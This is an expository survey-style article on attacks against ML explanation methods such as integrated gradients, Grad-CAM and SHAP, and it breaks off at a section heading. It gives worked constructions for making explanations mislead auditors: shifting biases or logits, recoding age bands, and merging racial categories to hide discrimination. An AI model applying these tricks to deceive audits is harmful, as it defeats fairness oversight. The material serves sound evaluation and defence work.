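# Breaking explanation methods by hand: simple manipulations, automated attacks, and how to tell whether a method can be trusted

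## What an explanation method does, and what it means to break one by hand

A post-hoc explanation method is a separate computation that people run on an already trained machine-learning model to learn what drove one of its outputs, or what its parts respond to. Developers use such methods to debug models, regulators to audit them, and scientists to look for patterns that a model has picked up from data. They need these methods because a neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with a vast number of parameters, and a person who reads those parameters learns next to nothing about why it produced a given output.

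An image classifier takes a photograph and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class it can predict ("dog", "maze", "soccer ball"). The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities, $y_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$. The usual explanation of the classifier's output is a saliency map, a heatmap that highlights the pixels that supposedly counted towards "dog". A loan model takes a row of a table, with an applicant's income, debts, age and years in the current job, and returns a probability of repayment. The usual explanation of its output is a short list of signed numbers, such as +0.20 for income and −0.35 for debts. Both explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a score intended to measure how much that feature contributed to the output.

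This arrangement does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly shows what the output depends on. In *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger note that keeping the two computations separate is convenient because researchers can improve either one without changing the other. But the separation also means that an explanation can misrepresent how the model reaches its output, and an attacker can exploit this.

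### How the common methods compute

Let $f(x)$ be the score to be explained and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ the input features. The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score changes as feature $i$ changes and the others stay fixed. Gradient times input multiplies this by the feature's value, giving $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, by analogy with a linear model, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what it adds to the score.

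Deep networks are not linear, so the analogy fails even in simple cases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and the model's only feature gets no credit for the rise from 0 to 1.

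Their remedy was integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i f\big((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\big) \, dt$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the gradient with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with the baseline at 0, the integral includes the slope on the first half of the path and gives the feature the correct attribution of 1. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a few axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later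 work found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and they prove four characterizations of their own within a stated class of methods.

The choice of baseline can change an explanation even when the model and prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution mathematics, take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients splits the credit evenly between the two features, but with the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives all the credit to $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey regard each answer as correct for its own comparison, which seems right, but a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell which comparison produced them.

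Guided Backprop, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes how the gradient is computed. A network's gradient comes from passing a signal backwards from the output, layer by layer, and each ReLU unit normally blocks the signal if the unit was inactive on the forward pass. Guided Backprop also blocks the signal wherever it is negative. If $a$ is the forward input to the unit and $R$ the signal arriving from above, the unit passes on $R$ when $a > 0$ and $R > 0$, and zero otherwise. The resulting images are much sharper, but they no longer show the model's gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues pointed out.

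Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, starts further up the network, at the last convolutional layer, where the data still have a spatial layout. That layer produces a stack of grids $A^k$, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight, the average over its $Z$ positions of the gradient of the class's logit $y^c$. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

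$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse map, which software stretches over the photograph. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used in 2016, the map was 14 by 14 cells.

LIME and SHAP need no gradients. They only query the model and look at its answers, which makes them popular for tabular models like the one for loans. LIME generates artificial variants of the applicant by switching features off or changing them, records the model's output for each variant, and fits a simple model $g$, typically linear, to the results:

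$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z) \, \big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ lists the features that are kept, $x_z$ is the resulting artificial applicant, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to variants close to the real one, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players. Features join one at a time, in every possible order, and each gets the average change in output that it brings on joining:

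$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. A loan model cannot run on an incomplete row, so the missing entries need stand-in values, usually from a reference input or from other applicants. The exact sum takes $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The common version, KernelSHAP, therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted regression much like LIME's.

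Both methods thus run the model on rows that no real person would fill in, such as one listing a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. These inputs are off-data, meaning they are unlike any the model receives in use, and training has placed almost no constraint on its output for them.

Feature visualization synthesises an image $x^*$ that activates one unit $u$ of the network as strongly as possible, $x^* = \arg\max_x a_u(x)$. Selvaraju and colleagues observed in 2016 that such images describe the model overall rather than its prediction for a particular input.

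### Two directions of failure

An explanation can change although the model's behaviour does not. The classifier still returns "dog" with the same probability, but the heatmap has moved from the dog to the top left corner. An explanation can also stay the same although the behaviour differs. One loan model rejects applicants by ethnicity, another ignores ethnicity altogether, and the bar charts for the two look alike. With $E(f, x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$, and a tilde for the altered model or input (often only one of them changes), the two cases are

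$$E(\tilde f, \tilde x) \neq E(f, x) \ \text{ while } \ \tilde f(\tilde x) \approx f(x)$$

$$E(\tilde f, \tilde x) \approx E(f, x) \ \text{ while } \ \tilde f(\tilde x) \neq f(x)$$

Both patterns are among the ten common attacks that *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes in a single notation. Noppel and Wressnegger describe prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving attacks, and add a "dual" kind that changes both the prediction and the explanation.

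The standard reason for counting a changed attribution as a failure is implementation invariance, an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues named in 2017. It requires identical attributions for any two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs. An attribution divides credit for an output among the input features, and this definition doesn't refer to the network's internal wiring. The axiom is persuasive for saliency maps and loan scores, but much less so for feature visualization, which is about the wiring. Two networks can compute the same function through different units, so different pictures of those units may be accurate.

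The axiom also applies only to models that give exactly the same output for every input. If two models agree on one photograph but differ on nearby inputs, a change in the gradient can accurately reflect that difference.

In the second direction, too, identical explanations are a failure only when the models' behaviour differs in the respect that the explanation is supposed to reveal. If two loan models differ only in how they treat self-employed applicants, identical explanations for a salaried applicant are no defect. But a saliency map that looks the same for a trained network and for one with random weights carries no information about what the network learned.

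### Automatic and manual attacks

Most research on deliberately misleading explanations treats the task as an optimisation problem. In the usual version the attacker looks for a slightly altered input $\tilde x$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde x} \ D\big(E(f, x), E(f, \tilde x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde x - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad F(\tilde x) = F(x)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two explanations, $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any one pixel, and $F$ is the predicted class. Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani and colleagues, who presented their work in 2019, with the first attack of this kind. Their algorithm takes many small steps, each in the direction that increases the change in the explanation, and stays within the limits on the pixels and the predicted class. Other attackers run the search over the model's weights, by fine-tuning a network with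 an extra term in its training objective that rewards wrong heatmaps. All of these are automatic attacks: an optimiser or search procedure finds the change, and its objective rewards altering the explanation while keeping the prediction.

In a manual attack, someone reads the method's formula, finds a quantity that affects the explanation but not the output (or the reverse), and works out a change to the model, input or settings that exploits it, without optimising an objective. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) shifted all of a classifier's logits by the same amount, which changes the Grad-CAM explanation but leaves the softmax output unchanged. They drew a similar distinction between their attack and earlier ones, noting that theirs perturbs no inputs and involves no training or fine-tuning.

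Their first condition is a little too strict for general use. A person can also write down in one line a change that adds the same constant to every input value, and it takes no search. The objective separates the two kinds of attack, wherever the change is made. An attack can still be done by hand when the explanation method itself runs an optimiser. Otherwise, no one could attack feature visualization by hand.

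The labels describe how someone arrived at a change, and the difference between them is one of degree. At one end, a researcher replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the saliency map changes. This takes no ingenuity and is closer to a basic check than an attack. An algebraic edit such as the one by Lerma and Lucas takes more insight and comes with a proof that the outputs do not change.

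Hand-wiring is further along the spectrum. A lender could join a discriminatory rule to a harmless one and add a switch that sends real applicants to the discriminatory rule and off-data inputs to the harmless one, so that LIME and SHAP mostly sample the harmless rule. This design goes back to 2019, and Sarpong and Commey attribute its success to the off-data queries that both methods make. The switch is an ordinary classifier that an optimiser trains to tell real rows from artificial ones, so the misleading explanation results from the wiring rather than from a search for one. In full search, at the far end of the spectrum, the person specifies only the goal.

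### Why an evaluator should care about the difference

The logit edit needs no search and takes a few lines of code and a pretrained model, whereas an attacker who searches for a misleading input usually has to start again for each photograph. Lerma and Lucas noted in 2023 that anyone with access to a model repository could make their edit, and that a victim would struggle to notice it because the model's outputs do not change. A buyer who checks a downloaded classifier by measuring its accuracy will therefore not detect the edit.

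Simple failures can also happen without an attacker. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a network with more degrees of freedom than it needs may have two different sets of parameters for the same function, and that training can produce either, depending for instance on the random starting point. If a method's output depends on which set training produced, its explanations vary for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. Lerma and Lucas thought it conceivable that the problem they described could arise unintentionally in this way.

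Automated methods can also break explanations by accident. Some developers add a training term that pushes a model's explanations towards ones that humans drew, hoping to correct faulty behaviour in the model. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this closely resembles a fine-tuning attack, and they leave open whether the model's behaviour really changes or training has "accidentally forged" the explanation.

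For someone deciding whether to trust a method, the most useful difference is that a hand-written edit helps show whether the method is at fault. Suppose a saliency map highlights the grass around a dog. The classifier may rely on grass, or the method may be wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished the two. With a hand-written edit, algebra can guarantee that the edited model has the same outputs as the original, so if the heatmap moves to the corner, that cannot reflect a change in the model's predictions. The edit also shows why the explanation changed, because whoever wrote it had to identify the term in the formula that allows the change.

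A search can find a bad explanation without showing what caused it, and the fault may lie in the network rather than the explanation method. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), discussing the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, report the view that explanations there are fragile fundamentally because the network is. If an invisible change to a photograph alters the gradient, the gradient may well be correct both times, because the slope of the network's function changes sharply between nearby points.

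A manual attack usually exposes a flaw in the method's definition, but some attacks only exploit careless reporting. For example, someone can mislead an auditor with integrated gradients by trying several baselines and using a flattering one without disclosing the choice. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only when the researcher leaves the baseline unstated or presents the result as canonical.

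We can't infer from how easy a manipulation is how often people make it, or how often training produces it by accident. A lender facing a discrimination audit has both the access and the motive to alter its model, but it is harder to think of anyone with a reason to move the heatmap on a picture of a soccer ball. Lerma and Lucas demonstrated their edit in 2023 on one network, with a handful of example images, and gave no case of ordinary training producing the same effect. Their result proves that Grad-CAM on logits can mislead, but finding out how often it does so on unmodified models requires a different kind of experiment.

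## Changes that provably leave the prediction alone but move the explanation

For some manual attacks, a few lines of algebra prove that the model's output stays exactly the same. For example, an attacker can add a constant to every input and change the model's first layer to cancel it. The edit to the logits works in a similar way at the network's output. Recoding a column of data, such as by sorting ages into bands, has a weaker guarantee because the model may receive numbers that change its answer.

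### A constant added to the input

An image file stores brightness as numbers on a scale set by convention. For example, black can be 0 and white 1, or black can be −1 and white 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* that this choice can change a saliency map even when the classifier gives the same answer for every image.

Their construction starts from a unit in the network's first layer, which computes $w^\top x + b$. Here $w$ holds the unit's weights, and $b$ is its bias, a constant that does not depend on the input. If someone adds a fixed vector $m$ to every input and replaces the bias with $b - w^\top m$, the two changes cancel:

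$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Every first-layer unit computes the same value as before, so the later layers and the output cannot change. The gradient with respect to the input also stays the same, because the weights have not changed.

A linear model with two features shows how the explanation changes. Let $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $x = (1, 0)$. The output is 2, the gradient is $w = (2, 1)$, and gradient times input gives $(2, 0)$, which attributes the whole output to $x_1$. Shifting the data by $m = (-1, -1)$ changes the input to $(0, -1)$. Since $w^\top m = -3$, the bias goes from 0 to 3, and the new model is $\tilde f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3$. The output is still $0 - 1 + 3 = 2$ and the gradient is still $(2, 1)$, but gradient times input is now $(0, -1)$, which attributes nothing to $x_1$ and a negative contribution to $x_2$.

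Kindermans and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a reliable method should satisfy input invariance, meaning that its attributions should be exactly as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is. So if shifting the input doesn't change the model's output, it shouldn't change the saliency map either.

They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. In 2017 they trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each on images whose pixels ran from 0 to 1. They then derived a second network for pixels running from −1 to 0 by changing only the first-layer biases. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. In another test they added a checkerboard, so the shift differed from pixel to pixel but was the same for every image.

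| Method | Every pixel lowered by 1 | Checkerboard added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backprop, PatternNet | same map | same map, by the algebra above |
| Gradient times input | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same map | changed |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, zero reference | changed | changed |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | same map | same map |

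Deep Taylor Decomposition passes the output score backwards through the network. At each unit, it divides the score among the inputs according to their distance from a reference point. With zero as the reference, it is the same as the widely used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. PatternAttribution sets the reference from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output. Adding a constant to a variable does not change its covariance with any other, so no constant shift affects this version.

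Gradient times input fails on these images because it gives no credit to a pixel whose value is 0, and the shift changes which pixels those are. The digits are white strokes on a black background. In the original encoding, black pixels are 0, so the map shows the strokes. After the shift, white pixels are 0 and black ones are −1, so the fully white parts of the digit disappear from the map and the background shows up instead. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, didn't help in the 2017 tests because its maps changed whenever those of the underlying method did.

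The raw gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternNet (which estimates the input patterns that excite a unit) passed partly because the two networks have identical weights. Adding a constant to the input also doesn't change anything these methods use. Kindermans and colleagues pointed out that each method would give different explanations for two networks with different weights, even if those networks gave the same prediction for every input.

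### Does the baseline move with the data?

In the two-feature example, integrated gradients recovers the original attribution if the baseline is shifted along with the inputs. With the baseline left at $(0, 0)$, the shifted model gives $(0, -1)$, the same as gradient times input. These attributions correctly sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, $\tilde f(0, -1) - \tilde f(0, 0) = 2 - 3 = -1$. But the original baseline $(0, 0)$ corresponds to $(-1, -1)$ in the new encoding, and with that baseline the attribution is $(2 \cdot 1,\ 1 \cdot 0) = (2, 0)$, as in the original model.

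*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) includes an axiom called affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units not change its attribution. For example, temperature should get the same attribution whether the model takes it in Celsius or Fahrenheit, as long as the baseline is converted too. The paper notes that the axiom is satisfied by both integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley, the version of the Shapley value that fills in missing features from one reference input.

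This explains the odd row in the table, where the black baseline works for a uniform shift but not for a checkerboard. Kindermans and colleagues defined "black" as a uniform image at the lowest pixel value in the data. If every pixel falls by 1, so does the lowest value, and the baseline shifts with the data. But if the shift is a checkerboard, the baseline stays uniform, and the difference between image and baseline contains the checkerboard. A user who also added the checkerboard to the baseline would get the original map back. The 2017 result therefore shows a mistake that users of integrated gradients can make. For gradient times input and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the flaw is in the definition, because both measure from zero and don't let the user choose another reference point.

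The mistake is easy to exploit. In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues drew a cat by hand and solved for the shift that would make it appear in the explanation of a digit. If $\hat s$ is the attribution that the attacker wants for one image $x$, then gradient times input returns it when

$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\partial f / \partial x} - x,$$

where the division is pixel by pixel. In the two-feature example, an attacker who wants the attribution $(0, 5)$ needs $m = (0/2 - 1,\ 5/1 - 0) = (-1, 5)$. The bias becomes −3, the input becomes $(0, 5)$, and the output is still $0 + 5 - 3 = 2$. On MNIST they capped the shift at 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, from integrated gradients with either baseline, and from Deep Taylor Decomposition with a zero reference. Only the PatternAttribution version was unaffected among the attribution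 methods they tested. Anyone looking at the heatmap would notice a cat, as they admit, but a corrupted explanation of an audio or language model might have nothing in it to catch the eye.

One defence is to normalise the data before computing the explanation. Subtracting each pixel's average over the dataset cancels any constant shift, because the average shifts too: $(x + m) - (\bar x + m) = x - \bar x$. If both features in the example average 0.5 in the original encoding, gradient times the centred input is $(1, -0.5)$ in both encodings.

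That is consistent, but it matches neither $(2, 0)$ nor $(0, -1)$, because normalising has made the average input the baseline. SHAP also measures from the average. For a linear model, its value for a feature is $\beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its mean, as *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) explains. Kindermans and colleagues warned in 2017 that normalising would protect many of the methods against the shifts they tried, but not against every possible transformation.

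The other defence is to justify the baseline. With any single baseline, a feature whose value matches the baseline gets no credit. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes this problem for yes-or-no features coded as 1 and 0, where an all-zero baseline gives every absent item a contribution of zero. If a loan model rejects someone for having no guarantor, an explanation using that baseline cannot show that the missing guarantor was the reason.

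Sundararajan and Najmi described a good use for this blind spot in 2019. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and nobody can change their age. If the baseline has the same age and other fixed traits as the applicant, the explanation credits only features that the applicant can change. The same baseline would be badly misleading in a discrimination audit, because it sets the attribution for age to exactly zero however heavily the model relies on age. Anyone justifying a baseline therefore has to state which question the explanation should answer.

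Averaging over many baselines removes the dependence on any one of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends this over a fixed baseline, usually with rows from the training or test data as the baselines. The user must still choose which rows to use, because comparing an older man with other older men explains something different from comparing him with everyone. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) lists two drawbacks of averaging. The computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, and the user can no longer choose the output that the explanation measures from.

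### Is the shifted network the same model?

The two networks in the shift experiment compute different functions of the numbers they receive. If you give both models in the two-feature example the input $(0, -1)$, the original returns −1 and the shifted one returns 2. Implementation invariance therefore does not apply to the two networks, because it covers only networks with equal outputs for all inputs. They are equivalent only as complete systems that take a picture and return a digit.

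Input invariance assumes that the feature is the pixel's brightness, not the number that encodes it. Brightness is what matters to people looking at a heatmap, because they never see the encoding. But integrated gradients with a zero baseline isn't exactly wrong on the shifted network. Zero now means white, so the method correctly compares the digit with an all-white image instead of an all-black one. The map misleads readers who think it explains the digit without comparing it to anything.

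Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that no saliency map can fully avoid the problem. A linear model with $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, the weights and a bias, while a saliency map has only $D$ numbers. The shift moves part of the output into the bias, which the map doesn't show.

Srinivas and Fleuret proved in 2019 that a saliency map cannot, in general, satisfy two reasonable requirements at once. The first is a general form of completeness, which requires that the map and the input together determine the output. The second is that the map stay the same throughout any region where the network is a single linear function. Integrated gradients satisfies the first but not the second. In their example, the function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline,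 integrated gradients gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the point $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The ranking of the features reverses, although the function is $3x_1 + x_2$ at both points.

Their remedy was to give the biases a share of the credit. For a ReLU network, the output splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^\top x + \nabla_b f(x)^\top b$$

In the two-feature example, the inputs get 2 and the bias gets 0 in the original model, while the inputs get −1 and the bias gets 3 in the shifted model, so both total 2. The credit still moves when the encoding changes, so this does not achieve input invariance, but a reader can at least see that most of the credit has gone to the bias.

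### The same amount added to every logit

The softmax function compares logits with each other, so only the differences between them matter. If someone adds the same amount $g(x)$ to every logit, it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + g(x)}}{\sum_i e^{z_i + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_i e^{z_i}} = y_c$$

Adding the same amount $g(x)$ to every class's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, however $g$ depends on the input $x$. But it changes the gradient of the logit for class $c$ from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. An attacker can choose any smooth function $h$ and set $g = h - z_c$, which makes the logit for class $c$ equal to $h$ and its gradient equal to $\nabla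 h$ without changing any probability.

A two-class classifier with the logits $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = -x_1$ gives class 1 the probability $1 / (1 + e^{-2x_1})$, which does not depend on $x_2$. The gradient of $z_1$ is $(1, 0)$. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits gives $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $-x_1 + 5x_2$. Their difference is still $2x_1$, so the probability is unchanged for every input. But the gradient of the class 1 logit is now $(1, 5)$, and an explanation based on it assigns $x_2$ five times the importance of $x_1$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the probability. The gradient of the class 2 logit is $(-1, 5)$, so $x_2$ appears to be evidence for both classes.

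Lerma and Lucas carried out the edit in 2023 on VGG19, an image classifier that others had already trained on the ImageNet photographs. They took the network's last pooling layer, which summarises the image as a small grid, and added up the activations $A_{00k}$ of all channels $k$ in the grid's top left cell. They multiplied the sum by a constant and added the result to every logit:

$$t = K \sum_k A_{00k}, \qquad K = 10$$

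In one photograph, Grad-CAM on the logits highlighted a soccer ball for the original network and the upper left corner for the edited network. For the class "maze", the original network's heatmap followed the lines on the grass, while the edited network's stayed in the corner. A picture of a dog gave the same result. Grad-CAM on the probabilities produced the same heatmaps for both networks in every case.

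The algebra proves that the map can change, but it doesn't fully explain why the highlight lands in the corner. Grad-CAM's weights are averages over all $Z$ positions, so the extra gradient from the corner raises every channel's weight by the same amount, $K/Z$. By itself, this increase highlights places with high total activation, wherever they are. The highlight's position is therefore an empirical result, which Lerma and Lucas observed in a few images, and it may depend on how their software implements Grad-CAM.

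Further training would not remove the edit. Training adjusts each part of a network according to how that part affects the error, and the error depends only on the probabilities. Since $t$ doesn't affect the probabilities, training doesn't change the added connection. Lerma and Lucas showed that the edited and original networks would receive identical updates, even if someone trained both from scratch with the same starting weights.

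The obvious reply is to explain the probabilities instead of the logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove that this works. The gradient of a probability is

$$\nabla y_c = y_c \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_i y_i \nabla z_i \Big)$$

The bracket is the difference between the gradient of one logit and the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, also to the average, so the difference stays the same.

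Gradients of the probabilities, however, shrink towards zero when the classifier is confident. In the two-class example, the gradient of the class 1 probability with respect to $x_1$ is $2y_1(1 - y_1)$. At $x_1 = 0$ it is 0.5, but at $x_1 = 5$, where the classifier is almost certain, it is about 0.00009. Lerma and Lucas therefore concluded in 2023 that Grad-CAM, the method they had used to demonstrate the attack, may work better with logits. They recommended probabilities for methods such as integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a whole path, because those gradients are less likely to all be near zero. They also suggested using the logarithm of the probability, but in preliminary tests this made little visible difference to Grad-CAM.

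Using probabilities also changes which quantity is being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) computed Shapley values for the same simple classifier on three scales: its probability, its log-odds and its final yes-or-no decision. The explanations differed in which feature was most important and even in the signs of some features' values. For a classifier with two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the logits, so the shift changes neither the log-odds nor the probability. An evaluator therefore can't decide which scale to use from immunity to this attack alone.

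The claim that the model is unchanged is much stronger here than it was for shifted images, because the edited network takes the same input and returns the same probabilities for every possible image. Implementation invariance therefore applies in full if the probabilities are the output. In 2023, Lerma and Lucas considered whether the logits are the real output and the softmax only a convenient way to display them, but rejected this view because the usual training objective is computed from the probabilities. That seems right for models used only to classify. For a developer who also uses the raw logits, say to flag unfamiliar images, the edit would change the model.

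### Ages in bands and merged categories

A lender facing an audit can regroup a column of its data, which is much more ordinary than rewriting a bias. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied how much regrouping changes SHAP's ranking of age and race, which a lender may not be allowed to use.

Hwang and colleagues used two 2018 datasets from Virginia. One covers 46,144 people and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other covers 25,524 people and is used to predict whether someone has public health insurance. The models were ensembles of decision trees built with XGBoost, a standard tool for tabular data. For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. The researchers then sorted ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median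 age of its band, keeping the model and the explainer fixed. Age fell to fifth place, with a weight of 0.37.

The linear formula for SHAP shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender's data contain four applicants aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, and the model adds 0.1 to its score for each year of age. The mean age is 40, so the youngest applicant's age gets a SHAP value of $0.1 \times (30 - 40) = -1$. If the lender groups the ages into "under 50" and "50 and over" and replaces each age with the median of its band, the column becomes 40, 40, 40 and 50, with a mean of 42.5. The same applicant's age now gets $0.1 \times (40 - 42.5) = -0.25$. The apparent effect shrinks by three quarters because the applicant's recorded age is closer to the mean.

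But the input also now describes a different applicant, aged 40, which raises the model's score by 1. If that takes the score past the threshold for a loan, the explanation describes an approval that never happened. In the shift experiment, the altered bias exactly cancelled the change to the input, but here nothing cancels it.

Hwang and colleagues dealt with this by measuring fidelity, the share of people for whom the weights still add up to the model's original decision. This is a weak test, because an explanation can pass it and still misreport what the decision depended on, as the example of the person whose age fell to fifth place suggests. In their attack on age, fidelity ranged from 88.6% with two bands to about 94.6% with seven on the income data, and from 94.4% to 97.4% on the insurance data. At 88.6%, the explanation contradicted the original decision for about one person in nine.

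That attack isn't purely manual, either. Hwang and colleagues chose the boundaries between the bands with Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure suited to slow calculations. They ran 300 rounds of search, which rewarded pushing age down the ranking. For the attack on race, they just tried a few plausible groupings of the categories by hand. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people into a single category brought the importance of race close to zero. Fidelity was at least 98% for the race groupings they reported. The attack on race is the strongest result in the study, because an analyst could produce it with one line of code and defend it as routine tidying of small categories.

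In another set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues recoded the data before training and fitted a new model each time. With 5 or 10 age bands, the rank of age moved by as much as 20 places for some people. (The ranking has more than 20 places because each category of a feature such as race has its own column.) Where age had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five places. But a model trained without exact ages can't rely on them, so a lower score for age may be accurate. The results show that preparing the data differently leads to different explanations, but not that SHAP explained any of the models incorrectly.

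Splitting values apart can distort an explanation as badly as merging them. One version of SHAP estimates the output for a subset of features by averaging the model's outputs over the training rows that match the person being explained on those features. Sundararajan and Najmi examined it in 2019 with a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of its ten features and ignored the rest, including sex. Adding a tiny amount of noise to every value hardly changes the predictions, but it means that no two patients match on any feature. SHAP adds features one at a time, and the first one now narrows the average to a single patient and gets all the credit. Averaged over all the orders, every feature gets an equal share, including the seven that the model ignores. Baseline Shapley correctly gives the ignored features zero.

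An auditor can defend against recoding by asking for the data in the form used to train the model. In Hwang and colleagues' scenario, the lender prepares the data and the auditor has no say in how. They recommend that audits also cover decisions about how to represent the data. With a fixed model, some of the tampering would be easy to spot, such as a column of ages with only 12 different values. Merged racial categories are harder to object to, because there is no neutral way to group them.

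### How often the failures happen

A derivation for one network and one input is enough to prove that an explanation method can fail, and no later experiment can overturn that result. But it doesn't show how often the method fails, because someone chose the network to make it fail.

There is some evidence that ordinary training does not produce the worst cases of the softmax shift. In 2020, Srinivas and Fleuret asked why the logit gradients of standard networks look so orderly, often highlighting the object in the picture, when they could be anything. They suggested that a logit also measures how typical an image is of its class. Softmax classifiers allow this reading because Bayes' rule gives the softmax formula if each logit is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability density of images in that class. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit then makes an image more or less typical of all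 classes equally, which leaves the choice between them unchanged.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by adding a training term that pushed this implicit measure towards the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and more informative about the model, and pushing the measure the other way made them worse. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20% with the added term, though other settings did better. If they are right, an untampered network is unlikely to produce a heatmap confined to a corner. But their finding also means that a neat heatmap for a logit may show what makes a picture look like a typical dog, which need not be what led the classifier to choose "dog" over "wolf".

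The rate for input shifts depends on what users do. In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues called adding a constant a common preprocessing step. Two teams with equivalent networks could therefore get different maps without an attacker, if both used gradient times input or left a baseline at zero. Kindermans and colleagues didn't count how many teams do. The evidence on recoding comes closest to a rate, because Hwang and colleagues measured the change for every person in a dataset. Their evidence covers two prediction tasks from one US state and one type of model, and treats age and race separately.

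## Saliency maps of networks whose weights or labels were randomised

Shifting the inputs or the logits changes the explanation but not the model's answers. In a randomisation test, the tester deliberately ruins the model and checks whether the explanation changes.

Randomisation tests detect different faults from input-shift tests. Guided Backprop gave the same map before and after a constant shift in the 2017 experiments, but it was among the worst methods in the randomisation tests a year later.

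### How the tests work

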